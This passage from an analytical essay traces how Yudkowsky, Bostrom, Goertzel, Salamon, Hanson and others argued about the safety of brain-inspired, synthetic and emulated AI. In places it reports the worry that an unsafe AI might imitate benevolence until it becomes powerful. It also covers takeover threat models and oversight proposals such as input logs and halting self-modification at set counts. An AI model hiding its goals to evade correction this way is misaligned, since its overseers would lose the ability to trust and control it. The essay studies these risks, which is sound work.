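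In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky contrasted this kind of engineering with a path to catastrophe in which researchers pile one working algorithm on another, much as natural selection accumulated useful mutations. Eventually the combination becomes intelligent, and nobody deeply understands how it works. He added that not knowing how to make an AI friendly need not be deadly to people who know that they don't know, but that mistakenly believing the AI will be friendly is the obvious path to disaster.

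Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks from those without. It did well on photographs they had held back for testing but no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky noted that the story might be apocryphal, but he considered this type of failure a real concern for anyone building neural networks.

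Yudkowsky objected to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, that machines learn to predict human happiness and take those predictions as their values. He suggested that a machine trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In an email exchange, *Two draft papers*, the two disputed whether this example showed a general problem. Yudkowsky held that the problem was common to the learning methods Hibbard proposed, and that anyone can escape such a problem by appealing to some unspecified different algorithm. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem, because his examples came from primitive neural networks and from systems too crude to tell a human from a smiley.

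The army's photographs fitted two rules equally well, one about tanks and one about weather, and no learner could have found the right one from those photographs alone. Hibbard was right that a better learner would not confuse a person with a drawing, but a brain-inspired program and a conventional one could both have made the army's mistake. If the program had been readable, someone might have noticed before the army did that it was relying on brightness.

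The chapter also explained how an AI might keep its goals while rewriting itself. In 2006, engineers checked chips with 155 million transistors by guiding a computer through a formal proof, and a separate, simple program could verify each step. A proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps if a machine checks them all. An AI that could invent new designs and prove things about them might approve only the changes it had proved would preserve its goals.

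By this standard, the most powerful techniques of the time were unsuitable. Neural networks were opaque, and evolutionary programming produced code that passed its makers' tests but might also do something else. In Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario", researchers perfect a set of powerful, publicly available techniques that together produce unfriendly AI, and find that they must redo thirty years of work to build friendly AI.

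### Uploads and the 747

The same chapter considers the proposal to scan human beings into computers and improve them before anyone builds an AI. Yudkowsky thought this order very unlikely. A faithful simulation of a brain needs far more computing power than the brain itself uses. Long before scanners were good enough for uploading, researchers would have detailed pictures of neural circuits and would be trying hard to understand them. Raising an upload's intelligence would then require excellent knowledge of the brain's higher functions. He argued that anyone with all this hardware and cognitive science would already have more than enough to build an AI. He compared the plan to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, when it would be easier to build the 747 and have it upgrade the bird.

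Yudkowsky also gave a safety reason. Brains did not evolve to be modified, and small changes in their chemistry can cause severe mental illness. An upgraded upload might go insane and be clever enough to do enormous damage, perhaps by building its own AI. But he acknowledged that a kind person already has all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. He was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a good way to enhance them.

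Yudkowsky predicted that AI would come before enhanced uploads, but did not say how brain-like it would be. His argument about timing implies that if researchers understand much of the brain's circuitry before anyone can upload a person, the first AI may well borrow from it.

### Copying what nobody understands

Yudkowsky argued against imitation as a method in essays for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2007 and 2008. In "Artificial Addition" (2007), he imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers try to build adding machines by storing thousands of separate facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. When this fails, some experts propose evolving an adder, and some want to wait for computers as powerful as the brain. Others would scan a brain neuron by neuron and simulate the part that adds, or train a neural network without ever finding out how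 it works. All of them are trying to build an adder without understanding arithmetic. Yudkowsky concluded that people who are confused about something basic should try to remove the confusion.

In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that researchers must choose between logic programs and neural networks. He argued that disappointment with logic programs was no reason to expect success from a method advertised as their opposite. In "Failure by Analogy" (2008), he returned to the earthworm and asked why enthusiasts never compared their networks with its brain. He thought the usual artificial network resembled a real brain about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Nobody knew that a web of connected units was what made brains intelligent, and the long process of selection that had shaped the connections might matter much more.

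These essays show that resemblance is weak evidence when nobody knows which features matter, but not that imitation must fail. In the story about addition, scanning the brain and simulating the right circuit would eventually produce a working adder, though at absurd expense. Intelligence may also have no rules as compact as those of arithmetic, in which case finding a theory could take longer than copying the brain. Researchers have since produced very capable systems by training large neural networks without a theory of intelligence, which is strong evidence against the claim that builders need one, however much the brain inspired those networks.

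"Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (December 2008) recounts Yudkowsky's conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. The man hoped that people could build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answered that even if they could, they would have no basis for predicting that anything good would come of it. This objection applies even if imitating the brain works, so the success of neural networks does not weaken it.

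### The argument for danger, step by step

Put together from these texts, the safety argument runs as follows.

1. People may be unable to correct an AI that is much more capable than they are, so its goals must be right when it reaches that level.
2. The goals must also survive every change the AI makes to itself.
3. Builders can be confident of this only if they know what the relevant parts of the design do.
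4. Copying a mechanism because it works in the brain does not supply that knowledge.

It follows that builders who only copy cannot be confident that their AI is safe.

The first premise is strongest if "right" applies to the part of the design that determines what the AI learns from and whether it continues to accept correction. Programmers would not then have to write down human values exactly. Yudkowsky's 2001 design would learn them, and Yudkowsky and colleagues later suggested that an AI could do so by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains.

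A little arithmetic shows why the second premise is demanding. The 2010 overview imagines an AI making a million changes to its own code, one after another. Suppose that each change has one chance in a million of corrupting the goals, independently of the rest, and that nothing repairs the damage. The probability that the goals survive them all is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

To raise this to 99 percent, the risk from each change would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing could not establish so small a risk, so Yudkowsky looked to formal proof. An AI that detects and repairs its errors could tolerate a much higher risk per change, as long as the repair mechanism keeps working. A machine that never rewrites itself would not face the problem in this form, although its makers might still change it or use it to design a successor.

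The third premise concerns inspection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bank that uses machine learning to assess mortgage applications. The program isn't given the applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, the bank may find it nearly impossible to learn why. It is much easier to examine a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of explicit questions, or a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of one thing depends on others. With either of these, an auditor might discover that the program was using addresses and so penalizing people who had once lived in poor districts.

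Some AI systems are easier to inspect than others. A decision tree with a dozen questions is easy to follow, but ten thousand trees that vote on each case are not. An auditor also needs to know what to look for. Even so, a design whose parts correspond to things people can name gives the auditor somewhere to start, while a circuit copied from the brain may not.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky extended the point to AI that rewrites itself. They suspected that its goals would be easier to predict if it were built with methods based on probability theory and expected utility rather than evolutionary methods, though they called this controversial. They replied to Kurzweil's view that no barrier can contain an intelligent entity by arguing that an AI with full access to its own code could make itself hostile, but would need a reason to. They gave the example of Gandhi, who would not knowingly take a pill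 that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. The example explains why a mind might try to preserve its goals, but it assumes that Gandhi knows what the pill does. An AI built from circuits that neither it nor its makers understand could damage its goals by accident when rewriting itself.

The fourth premise is true of copying the brain only when people don't also understand what they copy. Kurzweil planned to understand each brain region before replacing it with a simpler program, and anyone who fully carried out his plan would have much of the knowledge the argument requires. The premise does apply to a team that borrows a circuit and moves on once the machine works better, and equally to teams that evolve programs or accumulate algorithms without ever looking at a brain. The argument is therefore against opaque machines, and it applies to brain-inspired AI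 only to the extent that imitation lets people build without understanding.

The conclusion is also about confidence, and does not show that an opaque brain-inspired AI would probably be harmful. Showing that requires two more premises, that most goals such an AI could have are bad for people and that a partly human design would not bring its goals close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky defended the first premise at length, arguing that all human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, so that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. But a machine modelled on the brain does not come from a random point in that space, and these texts do not settle how much the resemblance would help.

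An AI's resemblance to the brain might even make its builders careless. The chapter cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer that could attend to everything at once. When participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to imagine the computer doing one thing at a time, as a person would. If people attribute human limits to a machine described as nothing like a human, they will probably attribute human kindness even more readily to one that its makers advertise as brain-like. That would lead to the outcome Yudkowsky feared most, in which everybody trusts an AI that nobody understands.

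### Who ranked the routes before 2014

None of these texts ranks brain-inspired AI below both emulation and synthetic AI. Yudkowsky mainly criticized evolutionary methods in 2001 and added neural networks in 2006, and he and Bostrom criticized both in 2011, each time over opacity. A reader could infer that a half-understood copy of the brain would be among the worst designs, but the same inference would apply to an evolved program that copied nothing from the brain.

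The Institute was not opposed to learning from brains in general. The 2010 overview named "stable brain emulations" as a possible route to safe AI and proposed that neuroscientists investigate emulating people whose motives were already known. Two of its contributors, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, also argued for emulation as a platform for building safe AI. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon listed progress in neuroscience, along with better hardware and larger datasets, among the developments that could speed AI up, and noted that neural networks had already come to AI from neuroscience. Their argument concerns how soon AI will arrive and gives a reason to expect brain-inspired designs, but it does not compare the danger of those designs with that of synthetic ones.

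*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed proposals for dealing with the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It included human-like designs among the possible remedies, on the grounds that a machine that learned as people do might also acquire their values. The Institute issued a version as a technical report in 2013, but the journal published the survey in December 2014, some months after *Superintelligence*, so the journal article cannot count as an earlier source for the ranking.

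The explicit ranking came from Bostrom, who put the brain-inspired route last in 2014. Yudkowsky supplied one of the main arguments for that ranking, that a working machine is no evidence that its makers understand it.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, who was building his own general AI system, supplied a quotation for the front of *Creating Friendly AI* calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He later agreed in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) that advanced AI carried risks, possibly to human survival, but rejected the Institute's much stronger claim that anyone who built it without a provably Friendly design would very probably end humanity. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and could not find a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself.

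In Goertzel's reconstruction of the Institute's argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Because human values are complex and fragile, the argument went, a rough approximation to them may go badly wrong. An advanced AI would probably improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene, and would then probably have no place for human beings unless its makers had proved it Friendly beforehand. Goertzel replied that developers choose a design and then teach the system, rather than picking a mind at random, and he saw no strong reason why roughly human values should turn murderous. He expected people to have time to study weaker systems first, and thought that a sound theory of AI ethics would grow out of both experiments with those systems and conceptual work.

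Moravec and Kurzweil had both relied on a similar process of gradual correction, which is how most engineering has advanced. People built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and the engines gave physicists much of what they needed to develop it.

The Institute replied that tests on a weak AI may not reveal what a strong one will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because otherwise its makers would destroy it and it could not pursue its goals. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then not distinguish a safe AI from a clever unsafe one. Yudkowsky also argued that engineers cannot invent Friendliness when they suddenly need it and add it to a finished design as a module. If safety work begins only after experiments have produced a powerful system, engineers may have to start again with a different kind of system.

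This reply works against a developer who watches only the machine's behaviour. It is weaker against one who experiments to find out how the machine works, because such experiments are a way to gain the understanding Yudkowsky demanded. His own early proposals allowed for such experiments. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a complete record of an AI's inputs, from which investigators could reconstruct any past state and search for when it decided to hide something. It also suggests that the AI count its unreviewed improvements to itself, summon its programmers at 50,000, and stop entirely at 51,000. The remaining disagreement with Goertzel was about how much time people would have and whether lessons from weak systems would apply to strong ones.

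Researchers can pause a brain-inspired program, read every value in it, remove a part and run it again, none of which they can do with a living brain. A team might therefore copy the brain first and understand the copy afterwards, provided it did so before making the machine more powerful. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of it, so a careful team need not fall far behind. But he made an exception for a world with so much computing power that blind methods work as well as intelligent design. In that world, a project that skipped the safety work would finish first, and he thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing, but not if a hundred were.

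## Bostrom's argument that brain-inspired AI is the least safe

Yudkowsky objected to any machine that works for reasons its makers do not understand. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied much the same objection to the three routes and ranked them, while asking whether anyone should promote research on whole brain emulation. People who think emulations would be easier to control than other AI may want to speed that research up, but Bostrom warned that it could lead to neuromorphic AI instead. This would be a loss only if neuromorphic AI were worse than "the kind of AI that would otherwise have been built" (p. 237). He described a hypothetical case in which emulation is the best outcome, synthetic AI the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst, and in which pushing for emulation produces neuromorphic AI.

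Bostrom gives his reasons in one paragraph (pp. 244–245) and an endnote. He argues that engineers can copy parts of the brain without understanding them, that a machine made of such parts would not have human motives by default, and that experience with people might not help anyone predict what it could do.

### How copying leads to danger

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who build something from the ground up usually need a reasonably good understanding of how it will work.
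2. People who copy features of an existing system may not need that understanding.
3. Engineers could therefore assemble a neuromorphic AI from pieces of biology without a deep mathematical grasp of the whole.
4. An AI is harder to control when its builders do not understand it.
5. The makers of an emulation may not understand the whole either, but an emulation can inherit the motives of the person whose brain they scanned.
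6. A neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default.

Bostrom concluded that neuromorphic AI is, in expectation, less safe than synthetic AI, and he treated it as worse than emulation too. His argument depends on opaque machines being harder to control. He did not state this in the passage, but he had suggested something close to it a few pages earlier when discussing faster computers.

Bostrom wrote, "Imitation can substitute for understanding" (p. 244). The team copying the brain's memory system, with its fast store, slow store and nightly replay, may find that the machine remembers less without the replay. The team can then keep the replay without knowing whether it strengthens old memories, discards useless ones or gradually changes what the machine pursues. A team designing a memory from scratch would have no reason to add a replay until somebody had worked out what it was for.

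In The Conversation, Bostrom compared the two teams to students in an exam. A student who works out the answers probably has to understand more than one who copies a classmate's. He wanted the developers of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more intelligent. He said the mathematical route was more likely to force programmers to understand deeply what they were doing, though he did not promise that it would produce such theorems.

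Reinforcement learning, one of Bostrom's examples of a brain-inspired technique, shows how a machine can learn as animals do without sharing their motives. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and became about as good as the best human players. Its only reward came from winning, and it had none of the hunger, affection or fear that makes some things rewarding to an animal. A much more capable machine could likewise learn as people do but pursue something that no person would care about.

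In note 27 to chapter 14, Bostrom adds that neuromorphic AI may lack a human profile of cognitive strengths and weaknesses. People know roughly what to expect of a clever human. Someone who can write a good legal brief, for example, can also follow a conversation but cannot memorize a library overnight. The makers of an emulation could use this knowledge to guess its abilities at each stage of development. If a neuromorphic AI combined brain-like vision with an artificial planner, it might talk like a small child but plan better than any general. Testers who judged it by its conversation would remove their precautions too early.

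### What each route has in its favour

The three possible safeguards fall unevenly across the routes:

| | Builders understand the whole | Human motives | Human strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Not necessarily | Yes, if the copy is faithful enough | Yes, until someone modifies it |
| Neuromorphic AI | Not necessarily | Not by default | Perhaps not |
| Synthetic AI | Usually, if designed from first principles | Not by default | Probably not |

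Bostrom judged neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or synthetic AI because it may lack the advantages of both. An emulation can have human motives and familiar abilities, which help compensate if its makers don't understand how it works. A synthetic AI may be strange, but its designers can understand it. Bostrom could therefore rank neuromorphic AI last without deciding which of the other two was safer, a much harder question that he treated separately.

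Only the first column separates neuromorphic from synthetic AI. Earlier in the book (p. 29), Bostrom wrote that most AIs would probably be "extremely alien". They would think very differently from biological minds and, in their early stages, have very different strengths and weaknesses. He saw no reason to expect a generic AI to feel love, hate or pride, because programmers would have to make a deliberate, expensive effort to recreate such complex adaptations. Synthetic AI therefore has no human motives by default either. The points about motives and abilities are reasons to prefer emulation to neuromorphic AI, but not to prefer synthetic AI to neuromorphic AI.

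There may even be a case for the neuromorphic route. A design that borrows much of the brain might inherit some human motives, or at least some familiar limitations, whereas a design that borrows nothing would have these only if its builders added them on purpose. The table's two "not by default" entries could therefore conceal a real difference between a machine with a partial human conscience and a machine with none. A partial conscience could also be worse than none, and Bostrom did not argue the point either way.

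The distinction Bostrom proposed in note 12 between emulations and neuromorphic AI creates another problem for the point about motives. If engineers copied part of a brain and the result had human values, it would count as an emulation by his test. Neuromorphic AI therefore does not fully share human values by definition, which is not evidence of what engineers are likely to get by copying part of a brain.

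The definition also affects how dangerous brain-inspired AI looks on average. Suppose ten teams each copy the same half of the brain, and two of them end up with machines that have human values. If Bostrom counts those two as emulations, the remaining eight will look more dangerous than the method that produced all ten. A government deciding whether to fund such a team needs the average for all ten, because it cannot know in advance which group its machine will fall into.

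### The ranking is an average

Bostrom worded the ranking cautiously. He wrote that neuromorphic AI "may be especially unsafe" (p. 242) and that there was "reason to believe" it was worse than the alternative (p. 237). In the main passage he granted that some synthetic designs are no doubt less safe than some neuromorphic ones, then added, "In expectation, however, it seems that neuromorphic designs are less safe" (p. 244). He called the lack of understanding "one ground" for this view, which implies there may be others. He was also cautious about which route was best. In the hypothetical case he called emulation the "supposed" best outcome, and in The Conversation he suggested that the most attractive path might be to enhance people's intelligence first, so that more competent humans could oversee the transition.

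"In expectation" refers to an average over the designs that people might build, with more weight on the likelier ones. A simple model makes the claim more precise. Let u be the share of successful projects on a given route whose builders understand their machine. Let a be the chance of disaster when they do, and b the chance when they do not. The expected risk of the route is

u·a + (1 − u)·b.

If a and b are the same for both routes, neuromorphic AI is riskier than synthetic AI by

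(u_synthetic − u_neuromorphic) × (b − a).

The ranking holds if understanding a system reduces its risk and is more common among synthetic projects. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with understanding and 50 percent without it, and that 60 percent of synthetic projects and 30 percent of neuromorphic ones have it. The expected risk is then 26 percent for synthetic AI and 38 percent for neuromorphic AI. But if neuromorphic systems, as partial copies of the brain, kept enough human decency to reduce the risk of the poorly understood ones from 50 to 30 percent, neuromorphic AI's expected risk would fall to 24 percent and the ranking would reverse.

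The best case for Bostrom's ranking relies on the fact that u covers only successful projects. A synthetic project whose staff do not understand intelligence will usually fail, which is harmless, but an equally ignorant team that copies the brain may get a working machine. So even if both kinds of project attract the same mixture of careful and careless people, more of the careless ones will succeed by copying.

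The average is a poor guide to what a careful team should do. When Bostrom discussed whether emulation or AI would be more predictable after modification, he compared emulation with AI "engineered by competent safety-conscious programmers" (p. 242). Such programmers might make a synthetic AI that is easy to understand both as it stands and as it changes. But the fair comparison is with an equally careful neuromorphic project, such as the one Kurzweil planned. Most of the difference in how well the two AIs are understood then disappears. The argument is left as a claim about typical projects, and it depends on which methods people use.

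### When computing power replaces insight

Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Bostrom worried that faster computers could substitute for skill and encourage brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms (p. 240). He reasoned that if these methods tend to produce "anarchic or imprecise" designs, the control problem will be harder to solve than for a system with precise engineering and theory behind it. In The Conversation, he said brute force is undesirable for the same reason as neuromorphic AI, because either could succeed without its builders fully understanding what they are building.

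Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), one of the later sessions of her online reading group on the book, illustrates this substitution with a curve through all the combinations of hardware and software that play Go equally well. At one end is a clever program on a modest computer, and at the other a crude program on an enormous one. As computers become cheaper, more projects can afford the hardware that crude programs need.

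Because evolved programs count as synthetic, the synthetic class includes both the designs that people understand best and some of those they understand least. The class looked safe because teams without insight were expected to fail, but fast hardware could let some of them succeed. In the invented example, if cheap computing let so many brute-force projects succeed that only 20 percent of synthetic projects understood their machines, instead of 60 percent, the expected risk of synthetic AI would rise to 42 percent. The ranking would then reverse, because the risk of neuromorphic AI would remain unchanged at 38 percent.

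Bostrom could avoid this by treating brute force as a separate route, as he did in The Conversation. He would then be comparing neuromorphic AI with AI designed mathematically from first principles. This version of the argument is easier to defend but less informative, because it includes only the well-understood part of synthetic AI. Hardly anyone would dispute that builders have a better chance of controlling a machine they understand.

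How much this matters depends partly on whether brute force could work at all. Bostrom considered a straightforward rerun of evolution far beyond reach, but he also wrote (p. 26) that a more efficient search might reduce the computation needed by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude. In an earlier session of Katja Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano estimated that a successful search might be worth $500 billion, which would pay for about 10²⁰ operations a second for a year. He thought this was ten to twenty orders of magnitude too little. But researchers might gain about ten by evaluating many similar organisms together, much as programmers adjust all the connections of a neural network at once. They might gain another five by judging each organism in an hour instead of a lifetime, and a few more by choosing mutations better than nature does. Christiano thought there was a more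 than 1 percent chance that a clean theory of evolution would already make the project feasible in 2014, and called this "quite a frightening prospect".

Another participant, writing as leplen, objected that these figures covered only the easy part. Somebody would still have to devise tests that reward general intelligence rather than a collection of specialized tricks, and nobody knew what tests had done this for human ancestors. If leplen was right, brute force requires some insight, though perhaps into the tests rather than the minds that pass them.

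Grace noticed that evolving an AI has one advantage: its makers select it for intelligence, so they should know fairly well how intelligent it is at any moment and could stop at a level they chose in advance. Another member of the group, diegocaleiro, replied that any available measure of intelligence might be too vague, so the system could pass the limit unnoticed. Still, the makers of an evolved AI might know more about its abilities than the makers of a neuromorphic AI who tested it only after assembling it.

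### Understanding a design without controlling it

Even a design that people understand can be dangerous. Bostrom's example in The Conversation was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its definition is a few lines long and borrows nothing from neuroscience. Bostrom said that, as far as anyone could tell, AIXI would destroy the world, but that it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power.

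Bostrom discussed AIXI under brute force because running it would take so much computation, but its design is clear. People can predict that it would be dangerous because they know it pursues only reward. That knowledge is a useful warning, but it does not provide a safe goal to replace the reward. A team could have an excellent theory of planning and learning and still not know what goal to give the machine. In the model above, a is lower than b only if builders who understand their machine can also use that knowledge to give it acceptable goals, or at least decide not to switch it on.

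Designers who build an AI from scratch may still lack even a good theory of the finished machine. Bostrom (p. 23) thought any general AI would need a capacity to learn at its core. He described Alan Turing's idea of a "child machine", which starts with a fairly simple program and acquires most of its content through education. Bostrom noted (p. 29) that this idea suits synthetic and neuromorphic AI equally well. The designers of a child machine can understand how it learns without knowing what it has learned. After years of education, the opinions, skills and habits it has acquired, which nobody wrote, might fill far more memory than the original program.

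Self-improvement could also make a clearly designed AI harder to understand. Bostrom expected an early "seed AI", a program able to improve its own architecture, to make progress partly by trial and error (p. 29). Only later would it understand itself well enough to invent new algorithms. Even if its makers start with a completely clear design, after the program has made hundreds of changes because they happened to work, they may understand it no better than they would a machine assembled from pieces of the brain. First-principles design gives them a better starting point, but they keep that advantage only if they also require the AI to explain or justify each change.

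Christiano doubted that building a mind would make it easy to understand. Writing in Katja Grace's group, he said that people normally expect to build something that almost does a job, and learn why it almost works, before building something that fully does it, but that this might not happen with intelligence. He wrote that it could be very hard to tell what a machine near the human level was doing, "even if you built it". He was discussing why progress might take people by surprise on either route, but the remark also counts against the assumption that designers usually understand what they design.

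Christiano and Luke Muehlhauser also briefly discussed which synthetic methods were likely to succeed. Muehlhauser pointed out that the book's section on AI was very short and did not discuss the relevance of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Christiano replied that the question he found most interesting was whether such methods could "go all the way with relatively modest theoretical insight". He said most people thought they probably could not, but he saw few theoretical advances in deep learning between 1999 and 2014, even though it had come to work much better. Bostrom's average depends on how much weight such methods deserve, which he did not estimate.

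The case against copying the brain also has exceptions. When Bostrom introduced brain-inspired AI (p. 28), he described neuroscience and psychology gradually uncovering the general principles of brain function, which would then guide AI research. Engineers who worked this way would understand the principles they borrowed, perhaps better than a synthetic team would understand a program it had found by trial and error. In chapter 14, he instead imagined engineers "cobbling together pieces plagiarized from biology" (p. 245). Both kinds of project fit his definition of neuromorphic AI, but his main argument for ranking brain-inspired AI as least safe applies only to the second. He did not estimate how common each would be.

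### What early readers made of it

Bostrom complained in The Conversation that some reviewers had credited him with a firm view of when human-level AI would arrive, and said he had none. Even Katja Grace's reading group paid little attention to the relative safety of the three routes. In her summary of the chapter on types of AI, Grace came close to one of Bostrom's arguments when she wrote that an AI that copies only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human being. She asked the group for concrete ways in which a mind programmed from scratch would differ from a human one, or would probably be the same, but nobody answered in the thread.

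The group covered the ranking in March 2015. *Superintelligence 27* reduces it to a remark that an attempt at brain emulation may produce neuromorphic AI, and that "this is probably bad". The summary leaves out Bostrom's reasons, although it mentions that extra hardware reduces the need for understanding. Grace also warned readers to "beware of brittle arguments", since the chapter evaluated hardware and emulation through many detailed lines of reasoning. The strategic conclusion holds only if emulation research tends to produce neuromorphic AI, neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than what people would otherwise have built, and no benefit of the research outweighs the harm.

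Kenzi Amodei raised the most developed disagreement in that session, which was about hardware. Astronomers see a huge number of stars but no sign of alien civilizations, which suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space is extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, the obstacle is probably not a takeover by the kind of AI Bostrom feared, because such an AI would itself spread through space and be just as visible as its makers. Amodei concluded that people who accept this argument should worry less about AI and more about whatever else might destroy them first. That would weaken Bostrom's case against faster computers but would not change his ranking of the three kinds of AI.

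Only one exchange came close to discussing inherited motives. A commenter who worried that emulations would reproduce human cruelty proposed looking to elephants, which are intelligent but do not hunt or wage war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Both assumed that a machine modelled on a brain would keep the temperament of that brain's species. Bostrom did not expect this of a machine that copied only part of a brain.

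## The case for emulating whole brains first

Bostrom ranked emulations above partial copies of the brain, but he left open whether people would be safer if emulations arrived before other AI. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had already argued that people probably would be. They expected other AI to follow emulations, and hoped that emulated researchers would build it more carefully than living researchers could.

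In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on this joint work, Salamon named four stable conditions the world might reach: human extinction, totalitarian rule, runaway growth in machine intelligence that people control, and runaway growth that they do not. A world with emulations would not be stable, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than living ones. She thought that passing through such a world probably improves the chances of a good ending.

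### What emulated researchers could do

Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, gave three mechanisms. The first relies on existing knowledge of human psychology. Before anyone can run an emulation, people could choose whom to scan and design institutions that give emulations a reason to cooperate. Preparing for an AI is much harder when nobody knows what it will be like. In the talk she added that a laboratory could test an emulation, restart it from the same saved state and test it again, and then give it a narrow, closely watched role. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this.

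Emulations could also supervise later, less human-like AI, because they are software and their owners could run them fast and in many copies. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a living brain would have almost 17 minutes to think for every second a human supervisor had.

The last mechanism is that emulated researchers could think faster as computers improved, which would keep brute-force search from gaining an advantage over theory. Living researchers with faster computers can test more programs in a day but cannot think any faster. Salamon cited Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If emulations and their experiments both ran ten times as fast, an emulation could do as much thinking during each experiment as before. But this helps only if emulations do the research. A living programmer in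 a rival laboratory could still buy the faster machines, and a world with enough hardware for thousands of emulations would have plenty for brute-force search.

Fast emulations could also give a project with a short lead more time to work on safety. Salamon said that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with that lead ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. They would still have only four years of computer time for experiments, so most of the gain would be in theoretical work. No one knows whether a human mind can work for that long. Hanson (1994) warned in *If Uploads Come First* that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. Their owners could restart them from younger copies,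 but these would have to relearn whatever the older ones had discovered.

Salamon reported that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the "vast majority" of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. She gave no figures, and the participants were not a representative sample of AI researchers or neuroscientists. The poll shows that the view was common among people already worried about AI. Participants could hold this view without wanting to speed up emulation, because the effort might produce brain-inspired AI instead.

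### Hanson's expectation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected emulations to come first because he thought AI would be very hard to design. In the 1994 article he compared emulation to porting software, which means adapting an existing program to run on a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how it works, and emulation likewise needs no theory of the whole brain.

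Hanson later asked researchers who had worked on AI for at least 20 years how far the field had come in that time. They typically said it had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, he explained in *The Age of Em*, a talk about emulations, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?* he added that employers still paid far more to rent human workers than machines. His extrapolation depended on progress staying slow, but progress has since sped up enormously. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, contrasted deep learning's impressive progress with modest progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain, which he thought might not be feasible for decades.

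Hanson welcomed emulations for reasons largely unrelated to the control problem. In 1994 he predicted that they would increase total wealth but lower wages, and he recommended accepting them, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay them. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that richer civilizations are harder to destroy and that emulations, or "ems", would survive biological disasters especially well. He thought civilization would be most vulnerable to collapse or a seizure of power during the transition to emulations. To make that transition less disruptive, he wanted scanning and cell modelling to mature before computing power did.

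If computers are still barely adequate when the first emulation works, it will be slow and expensive to run, and others will follow gradually as hardware improves. If cell models are the last requirement to arrive, cheap computers will already be everywhere, and the emulation's owners could copy it onto millions of them.

### Slow computers and secure ones

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the emulation roadmap, reached a similar view in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They thought, with less confidence, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger.

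Slow processors weaken Salamon's case, though. A four-year lead gives emulations four thousand years of working time only if they run a thousand times as fast as people, and just four years if they run at human speed. Slow processors therefore give society more time to adjust to emulations but leave the emulations less time to work on safe AI. Someone who wants both benefits must hope that emulations start slowly and that the leading project keeps its lead until they are fast.

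Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that the danger depends on computer security. They considered emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if thieves can easily take it. Hanson had described the danger to the emulations themselves, since somebody who steals one copy could make millions more and torture them into working.

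Whether to publish the research also depends on whether computers can be made secure. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reason to think this was possible, so they tentatively favoured open science and free software. But they thought openness might increase the danger if insecurity was deep and unavoidable. Openness is also a drawback for Salamon's plan, because a project that publishes its methods gives away the lead it needs.

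### Bostrom's answers to three supposed advantages

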